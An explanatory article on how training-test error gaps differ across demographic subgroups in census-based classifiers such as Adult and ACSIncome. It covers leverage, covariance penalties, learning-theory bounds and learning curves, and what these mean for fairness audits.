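# Training and test error within demographic subgroups, and what the gap means for audits of unequal performance

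## What a subgroup gap is, and the census data used to study it

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It might use a person's age, schooling and occupation to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Developers build a classifier by fitting a model to past cases whose right answers they know. The model usually makes fewer mistakes on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones, so developers keep some cases out of the fitting and use them to measure the difference. They usually measure it once, for everyone together.

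The gap between training and test error can vary from one demographic group to another. A model trained on a table in which 86% of the rows describe White people may generalize well to new White people and badly to new members of a group with a few hundred rows. An auditor checking the model for unequal performance can then reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they measure errors on the training rows or the test rows. Much of the research on these gaps uses census tables, which are public, record race and sex, and contain an outcome worth predicting.

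### Errors on rows the model has seen and on rows it has not

Training error is the share of the rows used to fit the model that the model classifies wrongly. Test error is the corresponding share among rows that the developer kept out of fitting but drew from the same source. For a group g, let Train(g) and Test(g) stand for these two error rates computed only on members of g. The subgroup gap is

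Gap(g) = Test(g) − Train(g).

If a model misclassifies 60 of a group's 600 training rows and 48 of its 300 test rows, the group has a training error of 10%, a test error of 16% and a gap of 6 percentage points. These figures usually come from a pooled model, meaning one model fitted to all groups together, rather than from a separate model for each group.

A test set is only a sample, and an auditor really wants to know Pop(g), the model's error rate over the whole population that the group's rows come from. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define a group's gap in this stricter sense, as the model's average loss over the group's population minus its average loss on the group's training rows. A loss is any score for how bad a prediction is. With a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, their definition becomes

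True gap(g) = Pop(g) − Train(g),

and the gap that an auditor measures is

Gap(g) = True gap(g) + [Test(g) − Pop(g)].

The term in brackets is the chance error that comes from which rows happened to land in the test set. It averages out to zero over many test sets, provided nobody used the test rows to choose the model. In any single test set it can raise or lower the measured gap, and its effect tends to be larger when the group is small. It can even make the measured gap negative when the true gap is positive.

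The training sample is also random, and different training rows would have given a different model with a different true gap. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore define the gap as an average over training samples. (They also subtract in the other direction, so the sign flips.) Their work on privacy gives the gap a concrete meaning. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a person's row was in the training data, and can see only whether the model classifies that person correctly. When the model does better on its training rows, the attacker's best strategy is to guess "in" if the prediction is right and "out" if it is wrong. The attacker's advantage, which is the rate of "in" guesses for people in the training data minus the rate for people outside it, then equals the gap. For a group with a 6-point gap, and with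 equal numbers of people in and out of the training data, the attacker would be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-tossing.

### From disparity in training to disparity in testing

A disparity is the difference between two groups in an error rate, measured on the same kind of data. Each group's test error is its training error plus its gap, so subtracting group A's figures from group B's gives

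Test(B) − Test(A) = [Train(B) − Train(A)] + [Gap(B) − Gap(A)].

In words, test disparity equals training disparity plus the difference between the two groups' gaps. This holds for any model and any pair of groups, because it only rearranges definitions. It holds equally for population errors and true gaps. Some invented numbers show what it can do:

| | Training error | Test error | Subgroup gap |
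|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 14% | 15% | 1 point |
| Group B | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| B minus A | −4 points | +1 point | +5 points |

The model's error for group B is 4 points lower than for group A on the training data, but 1 point higher on the test data. The 5-point difference between the groups' gaps accounts for the whole reversal. An auditor with only the training figures would therefore name the wrong group as disadvantaged. If both groups had a gap of 6 points, the training figures would understate the error for both but still give the exact disparity between them. The auditor could not have detected the problem from the overall gap either, which is only 1.25 points if group B makes up 5% of the rows in both sets.

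Many fairness measures take the absolute value of a disparity, which hides which group is worse off. In the table, the absolute disparity shrinks from 4 points to 1, but the disadvantage moves to the other group. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, use an absolute measure. They subtract the disparity on the training data from the disparity expected on new data, mainly for demographic parity, a criterion that compares the model's average prediction for each group and ignores whether the predictions are right. This is not a disparity in error rates, but the same concern applies. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States, they compared men and women and found a noticeable difference between training and test disparity, especially when there were few training rows. The difference appeared under ordinary training and under three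 methods meant to reduce disparity, and some of those methods made it worse.

A theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) shows that a demographic-parity disparity in the training data carries over to the population if the model does not adapt too much to its sample and neither group is a vanishing share of the population. Both conditions are also relevant to why the gap between training and test error differs between groups.

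The identity only splits the test disparity into a training disparity and a difference in gaps. A large difference in gaps is therefore not a harm in itself, and it does not show that a model with a smaller difference would have treated anyone better. Suppose a second model memorises its training rows, so that both groups have a training error of zero, but still gets 15% of group A's test rows and 16% of group B's wrong. The test disparity is 1 point, as before. All of it is now a difference in gaps, whereas the first model had a 5-point difference in gaps that was partly cancelled by its training disparity. People in the two groups would notice no change in how often the model gets them wrong.

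Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds using 4,795 photographs, only 56 of which showed waterbirds against a land background. The model reached 100% training accuracy in every group, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. In this extreme case, no group had any training errors, so the disparity in test error between groups equaled the difference in their gaps between training and test error.

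### Two kinds of mistake

When the task is to pick out people who earn more than $50,000, a false positive is a lower earner whom the model places above the line, and a false negative is a higher earner whom it places below. A group's false positive rate is the share of its lower earners that the model gets wrong. Its false negative rate is the share of its higher earners that the model gets wrong. If h(g) is the fraction of higher earners in the group, then

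Error(g) = h(g) × false negative rate(g) + [1 − h(g)] × false positive rate(g).

The false negative rate and the false positive rate each have their own training value, test value and gap, and the disparity identity holds for each rate separately. The gap in overall error can be zero even when the gaps in both rates are not. For example, in a group where 20% are higher earners, gaps of +8 points in the false negative rate and −2 points in the false positive rate cancel exactly.

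Auditors often care more about these rates than about overall error, since wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals cause different harms. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes equalised odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups, as one of the most promising notions of fairness. However, each rate is calculated from only part of a group, which reduces the sample size. The false negative rate uses only the group's higher earners, and there can be very few of them in census data.

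### Adult

Much of this research relies on the Adult dataset. Barry Becker, then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, extracted it from US census data, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated it to a public archive, the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The archive's entry, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 rows and describes the source only as the 1994 census database. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data to the annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. They counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used the dataset.

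Each row describes a person over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income above $100. The 14 features are age, type of employer, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, position in the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, native country and a survey weight, which researchers often drop. The label records whether the person's income exceeded $50,000. The data include 32,650 men and 16,192 women.

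According to the datasheet for Adult in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), respondents reported their own race but had to choose from five categories. The datasheet also says that the dataset has a fixed random split of 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows, and that some rows describe members of the same household but aren't marked as such. If a husband is in the training set and his wife is in the test set, her row is not quite new to the model, so measured gaps may be a little smaller than they would be for unrelated people.

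About 7% of the rows have missing values. Many researchers remove these rows, which leaves 45,222, as Le Quy and colleagues report. The group sizes that Kulynych and colleagues give for race add up to 45,222, although their table prints 48,842 beneath them. The last column below shows roughly how many rows each group would have in a test set of a random third of the data.

| Race group in Adult | Rows | Share | Rows in a one-third test set |
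|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,903 | 86.0% | 12,970 |
| Black | 4,228 | 9.3% | 1,410 |
| Asian-Pacific Islander | 1,303 | 2.9% | 434 |
| American Indian-Eskimo | 435 | 1.0% | 145 |
| Other | 353 | 0.8% | 118 |

One extra mistake raises the test error of the "Other" group by almost a full percentage point, while the same increase for White people takes about 110 extra mistakes. Many papers merge the four smaller groups into a "non-White" group of 6,319 people. This makes the error estimates less noisy, but two thirds of the merged group are Black, so a gap computed on it is weak evidence about the 353 people in "Other".

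### What the $50,000 threshold does

In 1994 the US median income was $26,000, and Ding and colleagues place $50,000 at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A rule that predicts "below $50,000" for everyone is therefore right about 76% of the time overall, 88% for Black people and 89% for women.

This largely explains why a standard logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, is more accurate on Black people's and women's rows than on Adult as a whole. Ding and colleagues report that it classifies 85% of all rows correctly, but 91.4% of Black people's rows and 92.7% of women's. However, it improves less on the no-features rule for the Black rows, where it cuts the error from about 12% to 8.6%, removing a little over a quarter of the mistakes. Overall, it cuts the error from about 24% to 15%,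 removing nearly two fifths.

So a small group can have either a high or a low error rate. *FairTest* (2015) found that 88% of Black people in Adult fall below the $50,000 threshold, against 75% of White people and 73% of Asian people. The Asian-Pacific Islander group is less than a third the size of the Black group, yet the no-features rule misclassifies 27% of its members, a slightly higher rate than for White people. In Adult, a group's error rate, as distinct from the gap between its training and test error, depends heavily on where its incomes lie relative to the threshold.

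A group with low overall error can also have a higher rate of the mistakes that harm its members. Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult from the original survey, with slightly more rows (49,531), and fitted gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before. The model's false negative rate, the share of higher earners it missed, was 42.0% for White people and 53.5% for Black people, a disparity of 11.5 points against Black people. But only about 12% of Black people in the data are higher earners, so these misses add roughly 6.4 points to the group's overall error (0.12 × 53.5). About 25% of White people are higher earners, so misses add 10.5 points to their overall error. An auditor who looked only at overall error could easily conclude that the model favours Black people.

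Those false negative rates are calculated from few rows. About 12% of the 4,228 Black rows, or about 500, are higher earners, and a one-third test set would hold about 170 of them. If a quarter of the "Other" group were higher earners, as in Adult as a whole, its share of the test set would contain about 29, and missing one more of them would raise the false negative rate by more than 3 points.

The rebuilt data keep each person's actual income, so Ding and colleagues could set the threshold anywhere between $6,000 and $70,000. Accuracy and the disparities between men and women both changed substantially as they moved it. Making the model select both sexes at equal rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The datasheet in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* warns against drawing broad conclusions from Adult alone, and that seems right for gaps too. If the no-features rule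 is wrong for only 12% of a group, there is limited room for a large gap in overall error unless the model does worse than that rule on new members of the group.

### ACSIncome

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome to replace Adult. It draws on the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Households are legally required to respond, and the Bureau publishes the responses of a subset. ACSIncome applies nearly the same filters as Adult and keeps the $50,000 threshold. Its 2018 national version has 1,599,229 rows, about 33 times as many as Adult. It also has versions for every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can fit a model in one place or year and test it in another.

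It has ten features, which *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) lists as age, class of worker, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship, usual weekly hours, sex and race. Race has nine codes, compared with five in Adult. The two income classes are more balanced than in Adult because the dollar threshold stayed the same while incomes rose for 24 years. Predicting "below $50,000" for everyone is correct 63.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for logistic regression and 79.7% for gradient-boosted trees.

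The extra rows help most with small groups. The California portion for 2018 has 195,665 rows, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) reports that they are 62% White, 17% Asian and 5% Black. That means about 9,800 Black people, more than twice the number in the whole of Adult after cleaning. Larger groups make the measured gaps steadier, but disparities in error between Black and White people persist in the larger data.

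Neither dataset is a representative sample of the US population. The appendix to *Retiring Adult* notes that the rows represent the country only when the survey weights are applied. Without them, Pop(g) refers to the population as the survey sampled it, which may overrepresent some kinds of people and underrepresent others. The same appendix recommends cross-validation instead of a single fixed split. The researcher divides the rows into several parts and, for each part, fits the model on the others and tests it on that one. This produces several measured gaps for each group, and their spread gives a rough idea of how much any single figure depends on the split.

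## How one fitted model comes to have a different gap in each group

Any single measured gap is partly due to chance, but a group's average gap over many possible training samples comes from how strongly each member's own training row affects the model's prediction for that person. Least squares regression has an exact formula for this. The same idea applies, less neatly, to classifiers and decision trees.

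### Leverage in least squares

Least squares regression predicts a number, such as a person's income, as a weighted sum of features. The fitting procedure picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimize the average squared error on the training rows. In this section, "error" means squared error, not the share of wrong answers. Suppose each person's outcome is some function of their features plus random noise with variance σ². No model can predict the noise from the features, so σ² is the irreducible error.

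The prediction for person i is a weighted sum of all the training outcomes, with weights that depend only on the features. Statisticians call the weight on person i's own outcome that person's leverage, h(i). If someone's leverage is 0.02, raising their recorded income by $1,000 would raise the model's prediction for them by $20. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the training rows add up to the number of coefficients.

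Now imagine a new person with exactly the same features as person i but a fresh draw of noise. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, set out the facts needed to compare the two. Fitting pulls the prediction towards person i's own outcome, noise included, which lowers the expected training error by h(i)σ². The noise in the training outcomes also makes the prediction vary from one training sample to the next, which raises the expected error for the new person by h(i)σ². So

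Expected training error(i) = σ² − h(i)σ² + bias(i)²

Expected test error(i) = σ² + h(i)σ² + bias(i)²

Gap(i) = 2h(i)σ².

Half of the gap comes from a training error that is too low, and half from variance in the model. The bias is the amount by which the predictions, averaged over training samples, miss the true value. It is the same in both lines and cancels. Averaging over the members of a group gives

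Gap(g) = 2σ² × average leverage in group g.

For all n rows together, the average leverage is p/n, where p is the number of coefficients, and the gap is 2σ²p/n.

Consider a training table with 10,000 rows, 100 of them from a minority, and a model with 20 coefficients. Let the noise variance be 1, let the features have the same distribution in both groups, and assume that the model has no bias. In a pooled model the average leverage is 20/10,000 in each group, so each group has a gap of 0.004. If the developer fits a separate model to each group, the majority's gap is still 0.004 (2 × 20/9,900), but the minority's is 0.4 (2 × 20/100). There are also cases in between, where the model is pooled but some coefficients take a separate value for the minority:

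| Model | Minority's average leverage | Minority's training error | Minority's test error | Minority's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all 20 coefficients shared | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.004 |
| Pooled, 1 coefficient separate | 0.012 | 0.988 | 1.012 | 0.024 |
| Pooled, 5 coefficients separate | 0.052 | 0.949 | 1.052 | 0.103 |
| Two separate models | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1.200 | 0.400 |

The majority's gap stays at about 0.004 throughout. A group's small size alone does not create a large gap. In the fully shared model, the 100 minority rows have no more leverage than any others, because 9,900 other rows help determine the same coefficients. The minority's gap grows when the model has coefficients that only the minority's rows can determine, and each one adds about 2/100, or 0.02.

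Unusual feature values have a similar effect. Suppose all 20 coefficients are shared, but the minority's feature values are three times as spread out around the same averages. The minority's average leverage rises to about 0.016 and its gap to about 0.032, eight times the earlier figure. Rare categories have an even larger effect. If the model has a coefficient for a native country that only five people in the training data share, each of them has a leverage of at least 1/5, and so a gap of at least 0.4, however large the rest of the table is. If only one person comes from that country, the model fits that person's outcome exactly, so their training error is zero, but a new person with the same features has an expected error of 2.

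The noise variance can also differ between groups. In the gap, each person's leverage multiplies the noise variance at their own feature values, so a group with less predictable outcomes has a larger gap at the same leverage.

### A small gap can accompany a large error

Because bias cancels out of the gap between training and test error, a pooled model can be badly wrong about a minority and still have almost no gap there. Suppose minority members' true outcomes are one unit higher than those of majority members with the same features. A model that uses the same coefficients for both groups underpredicts the minority's outcomes by nearly one unit on average. Its test error for the minority is about 1.98, but its gap is only 0.004. Giving the minority its own intercept, one extra coefficient, cuts the test error to 1.012 and raises the gap sixfold, to 0.024.

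Something similar may happen during training. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study gradient descent, which fits a model by making many small adjustments to its coefficients. They show that when the groups differ in size and variance, a model trained on everyone tends for a while to learn only the majority's traits, and they give a lower limit on the additional training it then needs. The leverage argument suggests that if a developer stopped training during that stage, the minority would have a small gap and a large error.

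Regularisation can push a model in the same direction. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty γ that shrinks coefficients towards zero. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), a review of ways to estimate test error, gives the remaining capacity as a sum of terms e/(e + γ), where e measures how much information the training rows hold about one direction in the feature space. In the example above, e is about 10,000 for a typical shared coefficient and about 100 for a coefficient that only the minority uses. With γ = 100, the shared coefficient keeps 99% of its capacity and the minority's keeps half. This shrinks the minority's gap, but also the model's estimate of how the minority really differs from the majority.

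### New people with new features

So far the new person has had exactly the same features as someone in the training data. Real test rows contain new combinations, which makes prediction harder. For normally distributed features and a correct linear model, Rosset and Tibshirani give the exact gap as

Gap = (σ²p/n) × [2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)].

The second term in the brackets is negligible for the pooled model, but it raises the gap from 0.40 to about 0.45 for the separate minority model, with n = 100 and p = 20. When the true relationship is not linear, bias no longer cancels completely, because least squares tends to be further off at new feature values than at those it was fitted to. In simulations with 100 rows and 50 features, the part of the formula that covers new feature values was very accurate for normally distributed features but too low for features with long tails. Capital gains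 in Adult have a long tail, since most people have none and a few have a great deal. These effects don't change the ranking in the example, but they mean that counting coefficients will tend to understate the gap for a small group with its own model.

### From squared error to wrong answers

Leverage is a special case of a more general quantity. For any fitting method judged by squared error, the expected gap for person i is

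Gap(i) = 2 × covariance between person i's training outcome and the model's prediction for person i,

again for a new outcome at the same feature values. The covariance measures how far the two move together over repeated training samples. Statisticians call it a covariance penalty, because they add it to the training error to estimate the test error.

Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, showed that a similar formula holds for classifiers judged by their share of wrong answers. If π is the probability that a person with i's features earns more than $50,000, then

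Gap(i) = 2π(1 − π) × S(i).

Here S(i), the person's self-influence, is the probability that the model places them above the line when their training row records them as above it, minus the probability that it does so when their row records them as below it. Efron states the result as an average over all rows, but it holds for each row, so a group's expected gap is the average of its members' expected gaps.

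The factor 2π(1 − π) is at its largest, one half, for people whose outcome is a coin toss, and falls towards zero for people whose outcome is nearly certain. Self-influence depends on how close the person is to the model's decision threshold, since one row can rarely change a prediction that is far from it. For logistic regression, Efron derives the approximation

S(i) ≈ √d × φ(c/√d),

where c is the person's distance from the threshold in log-odds, d is the variance of their fitted log-odds across training samples, and φ is the bell curve. The variance d plays the role that leverage plays in least squares. Take a person exactly at the threshold, with an even chance of being a higher earner and a standard deviation of 0.2 in their fitted log-odds. Their expected gap is about 4 percentage points. Someone with the same standard deviation but only a 12% chance of high earnings has practically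 no gap at all. A group can therefore have a larger gap in error rate simply because more of its members are near the threshold, even if its features are ordinary and it is large.

Efron's example uses a football player's field-goal record. A logistic regression predicted whether each kick would succeed from its distance. Fitted to 100 kicks, it got 31 wrong, and the formula gave an estimated gap of 1.2 points. Fitted to a random 20 of those kicks, it got 8 wrong, with an estimated gap of 6.6 points. The model had two coefficients in both cases, so p/n was five times as large with 20 kicks as with 100. The estimated gap grew by a similar factor, a little over five.

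The formula gives the average gap over training samples, and the gap for a single model can be far from that average. Efron ran 100 simulated trials with 20 rows each, in which the average training error was 25.4% and the average true error was 34.2%. The estimated gap was nearly right on average. Across trials, however, its correlation with the actual gap was −0.84, so trials with higher estimates tended to have smaller actual gaps. An auditor could use covariance penalties to understand why one group's gap is usually larger than another's, but should not use them to judge a single fitted model.

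Outside least squares, the number of coefficients is also only a rough guide to capacity. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* describes simulations based on 200 transplant patients and a logistic regression with 17 coefficients. The covariances added up to about 23, on a scale where the total should in theory be 17.

### Measured gaps in small networks

Census models, at least those of modest size, seem to behave much like the shared model in the example. In *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, Naidu (2026) trained a small neural network on 70% of 50,000 ACSIncome rows from California, Texas and New York, leaving race and sex out of the features. Over 50 runs, the average gap was 0.65 percentage points for White people and 0.56 for everyone else, and 0.64 for men and 0.54 for women. These averages are probably a little high, because Naidu counted negative gaps as zero.

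The same kind of network had larger and less equal gaps on text. Naidu used 37,900 online biographies to predict whether each person was a professor or a nurse, and found gaps of 2.9 points for men and 4.5 for women. The network received 200 features extracted from the text, which probably made it easier to fit individual people than the handful of census columns did.

Naidu also trained the networks with differential privacy, which limits how much any one row can change the model by capping each row's contribution at every training step and adding random noise. If self-influence causes the gap, capping it should shrink the gap in every group. On ACSIncome, the loosest privacy setting cut the gap from 0.65 to 0.37 points for White people and from 0.56 to 0.34 for others. This fits the theory, but differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance.

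### Trees that fit every training row

A decision tree uses a series of questions about people's features to sort them into end groups, or leaves. It predicts the leaf's average or majority outcome for everyone in that leaf. If the questions were fixed in advance, each person in a leaf with m training rows would have a leverage of 1/m. One tree in *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* has a leaf of 29 transplant patients, which would give each of them a leverage of about 0.03. Their true self-influence is higher because the algorithm used the same outcomes to choose the questions.

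Now let the tree grow until it classifies every training row correctly. It can do this as long as no two people with identical features have different outcomes. Training error is then zero in every group, so

Gap(g) = Test(g) for every group g.

As with the waterbird classifier described earlier, the gap then contains no information beyond the test error.

Each training row completely determines the tree's prediction for that person, so S(i) = 1 in Efron's formula. For a new person with the same features, the formula gives a gap of 2π(1 − π), the chance that two people with those features have different outcomes. The gap therefore depends on how unpredictable the group's outcomes are, not on its size. In Adult, about 12% of Black people and 25% of White people are higher earners, so the average of 2π(1 − π) can be at most 21 points for Black people and 37.5 for White people. The actual averages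 must be lower because the features help predict income, but the larger group has the higher limit. Group size matters again for people with new combinations of features, since the tree assigns them the outcome of the training rows in their leaf, and few of those rows may come from a small group.

Random forests average many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training rows. A typical resample leaves out about 37% of the rows, so roughly 63% of the trees are trained on any given person's row. If the trees are fully grown, those 63% classify the person correctly and outvote the rest, so the forest's training error is also close to zero in every group. An auditor can instead use "out-of-bag" predictions, which classify each person using only the trees that were not trained on their row. These predictions give an estimate of each group's test error without a separate test set.

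Something similar can happen in large neural networks. Only 1% of the training images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, show blond men. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that networks trained on CelebA to recognise hair colour have a large gap between training and test accuracy in the worst-performing group. A network can classify the few blond men in the training set correctly by memorising their pictures, but this uses capacity on individual images and does little to help it classify new ones.

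### Worst-case bounds

Leverage and covariance penalties describe an average gap under assumptions about the data. Learning theory offers guarantees that need much weaker assumptions, in the form of a limit that the gap will exceed only with small probability. The usual limit depends on how well the type of model can fit pure noise. Give each of a group's training rows a random label of plus or minus one, find the model whose losses line up best with those labels, and average the result over many random labellings. This is the Rademacher average, R(g), and it is a measure of capacity. For a loss between 0 and 1, Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, give the standard bound as

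|True gap(g)| ≤ 2R(g) + 2√[ln(1/δ)/(2n(g))],

where n(g) is the group's number of training rows. With k groups, the bound holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − 3kδ. For common types of model, R(g) also shrinks roughly with the square root of n(g), so a group needs four times as many rows to halve its bound.

These bounds can be very loose for small groups. Suppose an auditor wants 95% confidence across the five race groups in Adult, and two thirds of the rows are in the training set. The square-root term alone is about 2 points for White people, who have about 25,900 training rows, and 22 points for the "Other" group, which has about 235. Both figures leave out the capacity term, which would raise them.

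The standard bound also doesn't account for the help a small group gets from other groups' data, because it has to hold for every model of the given type, including one fitted to the minority alone. Cousins and colleagues tighten it by excluding models that a pooled fit could never produce, which is most of them, because they would do badly on the other groups. They hold the other groups' rows fixed, list the models that the pooled fit could plausibly select given uncertainty about the small group's own sample, and calculate the Rademacher average over that list. The guarantee fails if the list depends on the small group's training rows, so they define the list in terms of the group's unknown population and then use the data to construct a slightly longer list that almost certainly contains it.

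In a simulated regression with two features, the shorter lists had the following effect:

| Training rows in group | Rademacher average, all models | Rademacher average, plausible models |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.183 | 0.135 |

The largest group gains almost nothing from the other groups' data, because they rule out few models that its own data would not rule out. The smallest group's figure falls by about a quarter, and the middle group's by nearly two fifths.

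Cousins and colleagues also compared pooled and separate logistic regressions on simulated data, with groups making up 75%, 20% and 5% of the rows. The pooled models nearly always had lower test loss for the two smaller groups, but at the largest sample size, where the smallest group had about 1,600 rows, a separate model was better for that group. The leverage example leads us to expect this once the groups differ slightly. Separate coefficients have high variance when a group has few rows, and that variance falls as rows accumulate, while the bias from sharing coefficients remains. Their improved bound was no better than the standard one for ordinary pooled training on small samples. It improved on the standard bound more when the training aimed to reduce the loss of the worst-off group.

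### Bounds for many overlapping groups

An auditor may want to check combinations of attributes as well as race and sex separately. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and White women. If the four combinations are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, yet it rejects every Black woman. Checking more groups catches such cases, but the auditor has to limit which groups count. Any imperfect classifier has a 100% error rate on the "group" of everyone it misclassified, and an auditor who could define groups after seeing the errors would always find that one.

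Kearns and colleagues therefore require the family of groups to have a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that the family can divide up in every possible way. They measure how far each group's acceptance rate or false positive rate is from that of the whole population, and multiply this disparity by the group's share of the population. They prove that, for every group in the family and every model of the given type, the weighted disparity in the training data is close to the one in the population. The error shrinks with the square root of the total number of rows, not just those in the group. But the weighting makes the guarantee weak for small groups. If it is accurate to within half a point on the weighted scale, then for a group with 0.8% of the population, such as "Other" in Adult, it allows an error of more than 60 points in the actual disparity.

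Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that this weighting plays down harm to minorities. They remove it and bound each group's acceptance rate directly, so the formula again depends on the square root of the group's own row count. In defence, they argue that combining just two or three attributes already makes an assessment more nuanced, that the uses they have in mind often involve only about 4 to 32 groups, and that enough data for each group is often easy to get. The last point seems too optimistic for Adult, where some race groups have only a few hundred rows even before they are divided by sex.

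### Why a bound does not predict the gap

In the least squares example, the minority's gap was 0.004 in the pooled model and 0.4 in a model fitted to the minority alone. The standard bound is the same for both, because the type of model and the number of minority rows are the same. The bound of Cousins and colleagues changes with pooling, but it still has to hold for every plausible model, even with an unlucky sample.

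Measured gaps can be far below the standard bound even in large groups. Naidu's ACSIncome networks had 35,000 training rows, so at least one of the two race groups had no more than 17,500. For that group, the bound's square-root term alone is at least 2.3 points at 95% confidence, several times Naidu's average gaps of 0.56 and 0.65 points. The bound also tends to be higher for the smaller group, but the average gap in these networks was slightly larger for White people, the larger group.

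Some newer theory replaces the list of possible models with a measure of how much the fitted model depends on its training sample, which is closer to the idea of leverage. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* uses mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the training rows from the model. Its theorem on demographic parity requires this to be small for the group labels and features together. A model from which little can be learned about group membership can still overfit the features. The result is only an upper limit, so a model can depend heavily on its sample without having a large gap in any particular group.

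## The view that small groups have too few examples

On this view, a group has a large gap because few training rows bear on the model's predictions for its members, so developers should collect more rows before they alter the model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, make the fullest case for it. They object to the more common remedy of constraining a model until its error rates are similar across groups. Such constraints can reduce accuracy, and some methods equalise error rates by randomising predictions. In a hospital, that would mean deliberately misjudging how ill some patients are. Collecting more data can lower one group's error without raising any other group's.

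### Noise, bias and variance

Whether more rows will help depends on where a group's errors come from. Chen and colleagues split its expected test error, averaged over possible training samples, into three parts:

Expected error(g) = Noise(g) + Bias(g) + Variance(g).

Noise is the irreducible error. Bias and variance both depend on the most common prediction for each person across models fitted to many different training samples. Bias measures how often that prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance measures how often a single fitted model's prediction differs from the most common one.

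With squared error, noise, bias and variance add up to the expected error. When error is the share of wrong answers, noise and variance need weights. Suppose 30% of people with certain features earn more than $50,000, so the best prediction for them is "below". If 80% of the fitted models predict "below", the majority vote matches the best prediction and the bias is zero. The expected error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%, of which variance contributes 20 points and noise 18. Noise contributes 18 points instead of 30 because the models that predict "above" are right about the people who earn more than $50,000.

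Now suppose 80% of the models predict "above". The vote is wrong, and the expected error is 62%. Extra training rows that made all the models agree with the vote would raise the error to 70%. So reducing variance helps only where the model's typical prediction is already the best one.

The disparity between two groups is the sum of the differences in their noise, bias and variance. Collecting more training examples addresses a difference in variance, using a more flexible type of model addresses a difference in bias, and adding new features addresses a difference in noise. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors only if it adds bias or variance or gets more information about each person.

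The data-shortage view is a claim about variance. By the leverage result, the gap in least squares is twice the variance, so a group's gap shrinks as its variance does. An auditor can estimate variance by refitting the model to resampled training rows and counting how often its predictions for the group change. Bias and noise are much harder to separate, because nobody knows what the best possible predictions are.

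### Learning curves for groups

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training rows. Chen and colleagues assume that, beyond some minimum number of rows, each group's curve has the form

Error(g) = α(g) × n(g)^(−β(g)) + δ(g),

where n(g) is the group's number of training rows. The first term is the part of the error that more rows can remove. Its scale is α, and β determines how fast it shrinks. Doubling the rows cuts it by 29% if β is 0.5, but by only 7% if β is 0.1. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited rows, made up of noise and any bias that the type of model cannot shed. An auditor who finds different floors for two groups should expect a disparity to persist however much similar data the developer collects.

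Take two groups with the same invented curve, where α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10. The majority has 25,600 training rows, so its error is 0.8/√25,600 + 0.10, or 10.5%. The minority starts with 100 rows:

| Minority training rows | Removable error | Test error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 points | 18.0% | 7.5 points |
| 200 | 5.7 points | 15.7% | 5.2 points |
| 400 | 4.0 points | 14.0% | 3.5 points |
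| 800 | 2.8 points | 12.8% | 2.3 points |
| 1,600 | 2.0 points | 12.0% | 1.5 points |

Doubling the minority's rows for the first time takes 100 new rows and lowers its error by 2.3 points. Doubling the majority's rows would take 25,600 and lower its error by about 0.15 points. The data-shortage view is most persuasive in a case like this, where collecting a little well-targeted data removes most of the disparity. But if the minority's floor were 0.14 instead of 0.10, its error would stay at least 4 points above the majority's floor.

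The curve is only an assumption. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves from 265 datasets, built mainly to study tabular data. About 14% of the curves significantly break the expected pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. The rate was 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, but 27.9% for a simple neural network. These curves are for whole datasets, and a small group's curve may not be as orderly. Still, the assumption looks reasonable for the methods researchers most often use on census tables.

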